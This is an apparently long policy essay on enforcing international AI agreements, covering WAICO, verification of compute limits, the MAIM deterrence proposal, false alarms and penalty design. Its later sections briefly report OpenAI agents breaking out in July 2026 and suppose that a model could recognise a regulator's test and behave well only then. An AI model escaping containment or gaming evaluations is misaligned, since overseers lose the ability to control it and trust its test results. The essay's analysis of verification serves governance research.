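The agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new body based in Shanghai, shows what China is willing to sign. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) records that 29 countries signed it on 16 July. China was the first to ratify it, in November, and by then WAICO had 38 founding members, according to *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (EconoTimes, 2026). The agreement is a treaty, but its purpose is to set up an organisation. Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report for China's state news agency, list its contents as purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision procedures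 and membership. They add that joining will not put unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development, and that members will treat each other as sovereign equals.

China objects to other countries enforcing binding AI rules, but it imposes its own at home. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national regulations, and many must pass a security assessment first.

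### Rules that fall behind the technology

Technology changes faster than law, a gap lawyers call the "pacing problem". Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued that this gap is a reason to prefer "soft law", standards and guidelines that nobody has to ratify and that experts can revise quickly.

A US House of Representatives task force published a long report on AI policy in December 2024. By September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson was saying its proposals had been "rendered obsolete", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Johnson had political reasons to say so, because Congress was deadlocked. Still, if a report can become outdated in 21 months, a treaty that takes several years to negotiate may be out of date when it takes effect.

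A limit on training compute shows how quickly rules would have to change. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, governments would have to lower the limit about every seven and a half months to keep it from becoming more than twice as loose. The Kigali Amendment, which added a new group of chemicals to the Montreal Protocol, took 27 months to go from agreement to legal force. In that time, an unchanged compute limit would become almost twelve times as loose.

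But the same protocol also has a faster procedure, which lets a two-thirds vote of its members tighten the limits on chemicals already listed. The change normally takes effect six months after the official notice and binds every member, including those that voted against it. An AI treaty could keep the principle in the main text and put the numbers in an annex with a similar procedure. This would deal with most of the pacing problem for numerical rules. It would do little for a rule that had stopped measuring the right thing, which is arguably what happened when developers began getting large gains from further training and longer reasoning instead of bigger initial training runs.

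Governments could test this cheaply by writing a non-binding technical annex now, revising it twice a year, and checking whether the revisions arrive in time and whether the quantity it regulates still tracks dangerous capability.

### When one side cheats

Another fear is that only honest countries will slow down. The worst precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it, served as one of its three depositaries, and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The United States had already given up its biological weapons. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

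How much a country gains by cheating on an AI agreement depends on how long it goes undetected and which country was ahead. Suppose the United States leads by six months, both countries stop, and China secretly continues at full speed. If the United States finds out after four months and resumes at once, it still leads by two months. If its lead had been only three months, it would be a month behind. If the leading country cheats, the honest country falls further behind every month. China therefore has more to fear from a broken agreement than the United States does, although Trump describes it differently.

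The Soviet case also supports the argument for binding penalties. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors and no penalty of its own; a member could only complain to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The case is therefore evidence against unenforced agreements, and a voluntary promise would have protected the United States even less.

Even the leading country can risk stopping if outsiders would usually discover a rival's secret project in less time than the length of its lead. But if a project can stay hidden for a year while rivals are only months apart, the sceptics are right, because a severe penalty at the end of that year won't give the honest country its position back.

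### Surveillance and concentrated power

Some opponents worry more that enforcement would succeed than that it would fail. Jeremy Howard, an Australian researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, made this case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Anyone with enough computing power can train a model, so a government that wants to control training has to monitor who uses computers and for what. If it succeeds, a few companies and officials control the most capable models, and everyone else gets only the access they allow. Howard thinks this imbalance of power could be more dangerous than wide access, because the public would lose the means to defend itself or even to understand what the powerful were doing.

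Under an international penalty system, whoever decides that a country is in breach could cut it off from chips or customers, and would be under constant pressure to find breaches by enemies and overlook those by friends. Xi made a related complaint in July, when he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others.

The amount of surveillance depends heavily on the rule, though. The body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons inspects about 240 industrial sites in a normal year and doesn't monitor chemists' private lives. If only very large data centres can train a dangerous model, inspectors could similarly limit themselves to a few hundred buildings. But rules on research would require them to watch people as well as machines. Leaving companies alone also doesn't necessarily spread power out. Six companies signed the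 White House agreement described below, and one of them supplies most of the chips.

Howard's argument therefore becomes stronger as training requires less hardware. If a few dozen ordinary chips turn out to be enough to train a dangerous model, no enforcement system could work without monitoring thousands of ordinary businesses and universities. Researchers should measure the smallest amount of hardware that can reproduce each dangerous capability, and how quickly that amount is shrinking. But if it is shrinking fast, the case for controls would also become more urgent.

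### Parties that stay away

The threat of penalties can also keep countries out of an agreement. Climate diplomacy is the usual example. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus an extra 30%. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada, which was going to miss its target badly, withdrew in 2011. Governments then gave the Paris Agreement an explicitly "non-punitive" compliance committee, and nearly every country joined.

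Applied to AI, the argument is that an agreement without the United States and China would leave out nearly every frontier developer, so a weak agreement that both countries join would be better than a strong one without them.

Yet removing the penalties hasn't brought them in so far. The Paris Call on AI has none, and neither country signed it. WAICO promises not to constrain anyone, but its first 29 members came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, so the United States wasn't among them. Each government seems to care at least as much about who leads an initiative as about the penalties for breaking its rules. A weak agreement would also be worth having only if it changed what its members did, and the United States has now left the Paris climate agreement twice.

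The Shenzhen guardrails would be a good test of the sceptics' case, if the two governments ever publish them. If both countries accepted specific limits without penalties and changed their behaviour, the sceptics would have strong evidence. If they signed only when the text was too vague to restrain them, penalties were probably never the main obstacle to agreement.

### The White House agreement

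The administration prefers that companies make voluntary promises instead. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls" to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. They promised to give the staff in charge enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. Each company would also hire an independent outside auditor to check whether the controls work, and would set up a board committee to review reports from internal and external auditors. According to the text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

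Trump's voluntary AI safety accord has no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint about ten people to oversee it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote him as expecting the companies to police each other. They might do so up to a point, since a rival has the expertise to spot a bad audit and a commercial reason to publicise it, but a company that complained loudly would invite the same scrutiny of itself.

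David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, argues that the agreement doesn't need penalties because existing laws already punish companies that neglect security. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomes the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. This small change to the text would have a large practical effect, because an agency could act on a bad report that a board might prefer to hide. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise concludes that self-regulation needs the backing of binding enforcement or federal oversight.

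There was still little public evidence of compliance in early December. The auditors report to company boards, and none of the reported terms requires anyone to publish the results. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, so even a clean audit wouldn't prove that the agreement had changed anything.

OpenAI's recent conduct supports both sides. The day before the signing, it halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, though no treaty required it to. But according to Duball, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in, while executives pushed for faster testing.

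### How companies kept earlier promises

Five of the six companies had made similar promises before, the exception being xAI, which Musk had only just founded. Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024, including testing models before release, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

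OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the internal parameters that a thief would need to copy a model, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have good security that they don't disclose, so the scores probably understate what they do. The scores are a fairer measure of what an outsider can confirm, which is what a rival government would care about.

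Companies did better on a more specific promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers, later joined by four more, promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. About a dozen had done so by March 2025. The deadline seems to have helped, since several frameworks appeared in the last few weeks before it. xAI had only a draft ready and then missed its own deadline for finishing it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians then accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google disputed this and faced little penalty beyond the letter.

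Voluntary promises clearly have some effect, especially when they are specific, public and have a deadline. The September 2026 agreement is vague and largely private, and its reported terms include no deadline. A better version would at least let someone repeat the 2025 scoring exercise. If the scores rose without the threat of a penalty, that would be good evidence for the administration's approach.

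### Why a government may trust its own regulator

Another alternative is for each country to regulate its own developers. A national regulator can demand documents, send in inspectors and take a company to court without a foreign government's permission. If the regulator makes a mistake, the company can appeal to judges whose authority it accepts, and voters can eventually replace the people responsible. The regulator can also keep what it learns within the country.

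That last advantage matters more than it may seem. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for spying. A Chinese official deciding whether to let foreign inspectors into a data centre would remember that, and an American official would expect China to try the same.

The weakness of national oversight is that a regulator may go easy on a national champion, particularly when the victims live abroad. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day. The American regulator, which had certified it, resisted for two more days, until nearly every other major country had acted. National oversight worked in the end because other countries could close their airspace. They have no equally simple way to keep out an AI agent that attacks over the internet.

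National oversight is also incomplete in the United States. Trump opposes new federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked, so states have been legislating instead. When Trump named the agencies that would catch wrongdoers, he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, which mostly deal with crimes and foreign threats, and left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices companies. National oversight would look like a much more credible substitute for international penalties if a government severely punished one of its own leading developers for harm done entirely in other countries.

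### Deterrence without an agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher alternative. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals because it could use the system to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project. If every state expects this, none should try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already roughly describes relations between the great powers.

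Sabotage could begin with spying and hidden interference in a training run, escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and end with missile strikes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make these steps clear to each other, build large data centres away from cities, and improve transparency so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake. Unlike the Protective Actions in the annotated MIRI treaty, these attacks wouldn't depend on any agreed rule or council.

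The threat is credible only if a rival would really carry it out. Suppose it thinks the project has a probability *a* of reaching superintelligence, which would cost the rival *L*. An attack would stop the project with probability *s*, and the rival expects retaliation to cost it *K*. Attacking pays if

*a* × *s* × *L* > *K*

If *L* is 100, *K* is 10 and *s* is 50%, the rival should attack when it puts the chance of superintelligence above 20%. A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction won't attack, and its threats won't deter anyone. If the developer spreads its work over several hardened sites and keeps good backups, so that *s* falls to 10%, attacking is never worthwhile, however likely the rival thinks superintelligence is.

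Critics have disputed nearly every term in that inequality. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, doubted in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that sabotage would reliably stop a determined state, and warned that trying it could start a war. The Stuxnet attack destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them within months. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies could either miss a breakthrough or raise a false alarm that prompts a needless attack. OpenAI took days to learn that its own agents had broken out in July 2026, which is reason to doubt that a foreign intelligence service would judge such things correctly.

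Nuclear deterrence also has a clearer trigger. A state retaliates after missiles have been launched, whereas under MAIM it has to attack during a gradual process, at a point that neither side has defined. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has always worked with some ambiguity, and that the other options are worse. Leaders in the nuclear case were indeed often vague about what they would tolerate, but vagueness is more dangerous when a state has to strike first for the threat to work.

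Under MAIM, nobody has to persuade Washington and Beijing to accept a foreign judge. Instead, each government decides in secret whether the other has gone too far. For this to be stable, the two would have to agree on limits and let each other check compliance, which would require negotiating most of a treaty.

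## Can a breach be detected in time and proved?

Treaties and threats of sabotage both depend on one government finding out what another is doing with its chips early enough to respond. Governments can probably already detect the largest training runs, because a building that uses as much electricity as a town is hard to hide. Detecting breaches of a limit as low as the 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose is much harder. Proving a breach is a separate difficulty, because evidence good enough to start an inquiry may be far too weak to justify a sanction.

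### What inspectors have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Inspectors need to know that a data centre did the work its owner declared, that this work was within the rules, that the owner did nothing else with those chips, and that the owner has no hidden chips elsewhere.

A cheat will look for the weakest check, so if three of the four checks would each catch 95% of cheats and the fourth would catch 30%, the chance of detection is close to 30%. In the earlier example of a government tempted to build superintelligence in secret, the penalty would then have to be about 17, compared with 10 when inspectors caught half of all cheats.

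Baker and his co-authors, most of them at RAND, describe six sources of evidence that could each cover all four checks if engineers and governments developed them fully. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Baker and his colleagues treat satellite images and site inspections as supplements, because a determined state could get around them.

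### Data centres that inspectors know about

At a declared data centre, inspectors can count the chips, compare their identity numbers with a register and install cameras. These checks show where the chips are but very little about what they are doing.

To check that, the operator could record every job in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, including the code, the data and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors would pick segments at random, re-run them in a data centre that both sides trust, and compare the results with the operator's records. If the operator had falsified a tenth of the segments, 20 random re-runs would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

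The records would have to be nearly complete. In a 30-day month, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 at a realistic training speed. An operator that accounted for 90% of those chip-hours could still have used the rest for a prohibited run. Power sensors give only approximate readings, so they have trouble accounting for the remaining 10%.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey from MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour a cruder method that doesn't require access to anyone's code. The operator would split its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little bandwidth, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Inspectors would only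 have to check the cabling and watch it by camera. Better methods of training across distant sites could eventually defeat this. The last resort is to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, which works but gives up all their useful work.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set up a chip register and count the chips at declared sites within a year, and jointly monitor what goes in and out within two. They expect the limits on links to take one to two years, re-running declared work one to five years, and the sealed flexHEG devices two to five years. These estimates assume political will as strong as America's after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them.

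In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might need only several months to build and install monitoring devices outside the chips, while new features inside the chips would take several years to spread. Aaron Scher worked on both the Oxford and MIRI estimates, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

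The five-year effort has not clearly begun either. In June 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposed a device that would record a cluster's network traffic for later checking, but the design was still schematic. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical methods until research has made substantial progress, so methods based on people are the closest to ready.

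### Data centres that nobody has declared

Large data centres are easy to recognise from above, mainly by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. This estimate is based on a single test, in which image-recognition software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller sites.

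For each size of site, the table gives their description and the time the site would need to reach two possible limits, at the training speed used in earlier examples.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 9½ months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital | 29 days | 8 years |
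| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 29 days |

Satellites are therefore well suited to detecting breaches of a high compute limit. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, and finishing such a run within a year would take about 80,000 H100s. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 1,000 chips for a month. The imaginary company that secretly trained a model on 2,000 H100s would have drawn about 2 megawatts, and satellites would probably have missed it.

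All this assumes that the owner doesn't try to hide the site. If the owner does, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the largest of these would be difficult to conceal.

Counting chips is another way to find hidden sites. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and smuggled chips are especially likely to be among them. To rule out a hidden group of 1,000, an inventory would have to be 99.995% complete. No government has a nearly complete enough inventory of existing chips, but tracking new ones is much easier because fewer than 20 factories make them.

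People working on a secret project might also report it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for an early version of Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret project, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them would. With 30 people, it would fall to 26%. The real chance could be much lower, since a government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for years despite its enormous staff. AI agents are also taking over more of the work, so a secret project will need fewer people who might report it.

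### How quickly a limit goes out of date

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²² FLOP in about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3). The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored buildings could then complete the training run in 18 days.

The actual rate may be faster than threefold a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. At tenfold, the same decline would take two years, and at sixtyfold, 1.1 years.

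The range is wide partly because researchers have few comparable models to measure. One check in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a trend line to models that match an older model's abilities with less compute, and it requires only three such models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training. If that is right, small training runs may have improved more slowly than the headline rates suggest, and a low limit might last longer than the calculations above imply.

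Chips are also improving, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that their computing performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. Combined with the threefold rate, this reduces the power needed to reach a given capability in a given time almost fivefold a year. A project that needs 10 megawatts and cooling towers today would need 0.1 megawatts in about three years. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a 0.1-megawatt site fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

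The limits on research that Scher and colleagues propose could slow this down, but research leaves even less physical evidence than training does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods that might help, including ways to find covert projects. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely. They see monitoring the frontier as a way to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. This aim is more modest than preventing superintelligence for decades, and much more realistic.

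### Why most alarms could be false

Even accurate monitoring produces mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 data centres, ten of which are cheating. The monitoring catches 90% of the cheats but also raises an alarm at 5% of the honest sites. That makes 9 real alarms and about 50 false ones, so about 15% of alarms are real. If one site in 1,000 were cheating, less than 2% of alarms would be real.

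Inspectors can reduce false alarms by testing again. If they applied a second, independent test of the same accuracy to the sites that had set off the first alarm, about 77% of the remaining alarms would be real, and a third test would raise that to 98%. But each test also misses a tenth of the cheats that reach it, so requiring all three alarms would let 27% of cheats escape.

The tests may not be independent, either. A secret but legal military project might use power in an unusual pattern, refuse to hand over its records and forbid its staff to talk. It would fail all three tests because of its secrecy, and the inspectors would be far too confident that they had found a cheat.

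### The standard of proof, and who sets it

How sure a government should be depends on what it plans to do. Suppose a measure does good worth *G* if the suspect is guilty and harm worth *H* if it is innocent. If *p* is the probability of guilt, the measure is worth taking when

*p* > *H* / (*G* + *H*)

Asking for an explanation does little harm, so if the possible benefit is 20 times as large, a 5% chance of guilt is enough to justify it. If shutting a data centre for a week does half as much harm to an innocent owner as it does good against a guilty one, the required chance of guilt is 33%. If wrongful sanctions do nine times as much harm as justified ones do good, the required chance is 90%. With these numbers, one alarm would justify asking for an explanation, two would justify a shutdown, and three would justify sanctions.

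Baker and colleagues suggest a similar escalation. Inspectors would ask for clarification, then concentrate their checks on the suspicious site, then request more intrusive access than the treaty normally allows. In an extreme case, they could demand a shutdown while they investigated. The parties could also impose a partial penalty when the evidence is ambiguous, so that a state couldn't commit many doubtful breaches that add up to a major one.

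Engineers can measure error rates, but they can't say how much harm a wrongful sanction does or how much risk a country should tolerate. Who makes those judgments can matter more than the quality of the sensors. Under the annotated MIRI draft, a frightened government could treat one alarm as the "credible evidence" it needs to attack a data centre. If it did so in the example above, more than five in six of its targets would be innocent.

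It would be safer for one body to assess the evidence and another to decide the penalty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, largely works this way. It investigates and refers apparent breaches to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council. For AI, the technical body could publish its estimate of *p*, and the treaty could state in advance what level each measure requires. Governments would still argue about the estimate, but they would find it harder to change the standard depending on who is suspected.

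A treaty can also make proof easier by treating a refusal to admit inspectors as a breach. Refusal is simple to establish, but it is weak evidence of what is inside the building. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned to attack his regime. Many governments took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, but American investigators found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. It therefore makes sense to penalise the refusal itself without treating it as proof of a secret training run.

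Even a government that is sure of its evidence may struggle to persuade others. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing one. Russia denied it, and Washington was reluctant to reveal intelligence that might expose its sources. Its NATO allies didn't jointly declare Russia in breach until December 2018, more than four years later. A similar delay under an AI agreement could outlast the usefulness of the 10²⁴ FLOP limit.

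### When better monitoring exposes secrets

Inspections can reveal much more than whether a country is keeping the rules. An inspector checking the size of a training run might also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its chips, which data centres its intelligence agencies use, and how its best laboratory trains models. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), an account of what arms control can teach AI negotiators, Mark Daley of Western University in Canada argues that this can set off a vicious circle. A state that fears spying restricts access, which makes the other side less sure that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the fear of spying worse.

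Better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily make breaches easier to detect. An AI system that can spot a prohibited run in a stream of power readings can also use those readings to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments. A government also has to consider what a rival might learn from today's data with the tools available in ten years, so it may offer less access as monitoring improves.

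Daley's main example is the early 1963 negotiation between the United States and the Soviet Union over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspecting suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

The difference between three and seven inspections might have meant little technically. Suppose there were 70 suspicious tremors a year and one was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 4% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 10% chance. Inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors, so the real odds would be better, but no calculation could show that seven inspections were enough and three were not. Each number reflected a political judgment about how much doubt to accept and how much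 spying to risk. The talks also stuck on other points, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

By 1987 the two countries were willing to accept far more inspection. The INF Treaty gave each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, and let it station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so American inspectors could X-ray the sealed canisters leaving the factory, but only enough of each to tell the two missiles apart.

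Harack and colleagues credit new verification methods with helping to make such treaties possible. Politics probably mattered at least as much, since Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a deal and was ready to open Soviet sites to get one. The INF case suggests that governments can escape Daley's circle, but that treaty banned a whole class of missile, so a single one found anywhere was a breach. A compute limit lacks this advantage because AI chips are legal and the same chip can do both permitted work and prohibited training.

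The equivalent of the partial X-ray would be a test that reveals only whether a training run was legal. Daley calls this "filterability", and wants the inspected country to be able to confirm what the monitors collected and kept. Harack and colleagues describe how it might work. As a data centre runs a job, its hardware produces a short code that commits the owner to a particular set of data without revealing it. The owner later sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard. That centre confirms that the data matches the code, runs the inspectors' tests and releases only the results.

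Daley thinks it is still conjecture that this would work against a hostile state. His argument applies most strongly to agreements that need such detailed access. A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would need much less access, because satellites and chip records could provide most of the evidence. The choice is therefore between a strict limit that requires rivals to open their data centres and a looser one that they could monitor mostly from outside.

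### Rules on training and rules on behaviour

It is often easier to prove that a developer broke a rule about what its model does after release than a rule about how the model was trained. A regulator can buy access to the model, run the same test many times and invite other countries to repeat it. If the model reliably helps users build a weapon in those tests, the developer can't plausibly blame a faulty sensor, as it might if the evidence were power readings taken during training.

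But the proof comes late, when a trained model is harder to control than the training run was. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Trained models are also easy to copy and hide, so Barnett thinks it could be impossible to convince other states that a developer has deleted every copy of a dangerous one. Daley likewise writes that finding a prohibited run provides "information, not a warning" if someone has already copied the model.

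Testing released products also misses whatever a developer or a government does in private. Such tests would not have caught OpenAI's agents in July 2026, because the company was running them internally. A dishonest developer might recognise a regulator's test and make the model behave well for it. Compliance with rules on AI in mobile devices, such as weapons, is harder still to verify, and Harack and colleagues expect verification there to remain limited even after five years of work.

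Rules on training give earlier warning, but they can penalize harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. The conditional treaty described earlier would partly avoid this, because the size of a training run would only determine which developers are audited, and the auditors would judge the danger. Inspectors would still have to find the run, so hidden sites would remain a problem.

### What joint trials could settle

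Much of this disagreement is about quantities nobody has measured. Governments could measure them together before agreeing to any limit, as they have done with nuclear tests.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American officials later said the Soviets had probably exceeded the limit, but some seismologists thought the officials were overestimating the size of the explosions. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The two governments then agreed on better verification, and the treaty came into force in 1990. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing the monitoring system later used for the complete test ban. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, which could start with unofficial exercises.

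Baker and colleagues describe one small precedent, a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, to run safety tests using the confidentiality features of existing chips. All the participants were cooperating, so the pilot provides little evidence about how such tests would work with a government that wants to cheat.

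In a more demanding trial, a host country would set up test clusters of different sizes at secret locations, some compliant and some running a mock prohibited job. Teams from rival countries would try to find the clusters and identify which were running the prohibited job. The organisers would record how long each team took, how many sites it wrongly accused, and what it learned that it didn't need to know. Finding all of 59 hidden clusters of a given size would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the teams could find at least 95% of similar ones.

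The results could then determine the limit. If teams regularly found clusters of 1,000 H100s within two or three weeks, inspectors could stop a run of 10²⁴ FLOP before it finished, and a strict treaty would be worth negotiating. If they could find only clusters of 10,000 or more, and needed several months, the lowest limit inspectors could enforce would be about 10²⁶ FLOP.

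## Would a penalty deter, and would states impose it?

Even if the joint trials go well and inspectors can find and prove most breaches, an agreement still needs a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating, and governments willing to impose it. Setting the size of the penalty is mostly arithmetic. Whether governments would impose it is harder to predict, though there is a long record of how they have responded to treaty breaches.

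### How large a penalty has to be

A developer can join an agreement and keep the rules, join and cheat in secret, or stay outside. The penalty has to make honest membership the best of these options. A bigger penalty deters more cheating, but it also makes joining riskier for honest developers, because inspectors sometimes accuse the wrong party.

A small model from August 2026 turns this into two conditions. Its author reports having no formal training in game theory or computer science and used AI to check the calculations, but the algebra is short enough for any reader to verify. All amounts are on one scale, such as billions of euros, and the values are only illustrative.

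| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of belonging to the agreement | 0.48 |
| C | Cost of keeping the rules | 0.20 |
| G | Extra gain from cheating in secret | 0.35 |
| H | Cost of hiding the cheating | 0.10 |
| p_cheat | Chance that a cheat suffers the penalty | 0.50 |
| p_honest | Chance that an honest member suffers it by mistake | 0.06 |
| F | Loss from the penalty, such as a fine or a lost licence | to be set |

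Honest membership is worth V − C − p_honest × F. Cheating is worth V + G − H − p_cheat × F, because a cheat avoids the cost of the rules. Staying outside is worth 0. Honesty therefore beats cheating if

F > (G + C − H) / (p_cheat − p_honest)

and beats staying outside if

F < (V − C) / p_honest

In the example, the minimum penalty is 0.45 / 0.44, or 1.02, and the maximum is 0.28 / 0.06, or 4.67, so any penalty between the two works.

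If detection were half as good, so that only a quarter of cheats suffered the penalty, the minimum penalty would rise to 2.37, which still leaves a workable range. But if the gain from cheating were 5 instead of 0.35, the minimum would be 11.6, and a penalty that large would keep honest developers out. A gain of 5 is about ten times the value of membership, which is plausible if the prize is a decisive lead in AI.

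Raising the penalty can't solve that problem, but better accuracy can. If inspectors cut wrongful penalties from 6% to 2%, a range reopens between 10.6 and 14. In general, a workable penalty exists only if

p_cheat / p_honest > 1 + (G + C − H) / (V − C)

With the original values, a cheater has to be at least 2.6 times as likely as an honest member to suffer the penalty. With a gain of 5, the cheater has to be about 19 times as likely.

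Membership also has to be worth something, and in the model its value depends on the share of frontier AI capacity that the agreement covers. The example assumes 60%. If the share is 30%, the value of membership falls to 0.24 and the maximum penalty falls to 0.67, which is below the minimum. An agreement without the United States or China could therefore fail even with excellent inspectors.

The model covers one developer making one decision, with fixed values and no interaction between them. It also compares averages, which may not matter to a government that fears losing a war. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a penalty of 11.6 may be impossible to impose in full on a small one.

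The model's biggest gap is that it treats governments' willingness to punish as fixed. The 50% chance of suffering the penalty combines the chance that inspectors catch a cheat with the chance that governments then act. If governments became half as likely to punish anyone, guilty or innocent, doubling the penalty would restore both conditions exactly. But governments tend to be less willing to impose harsher penalties.

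### What the punishing states get out of it

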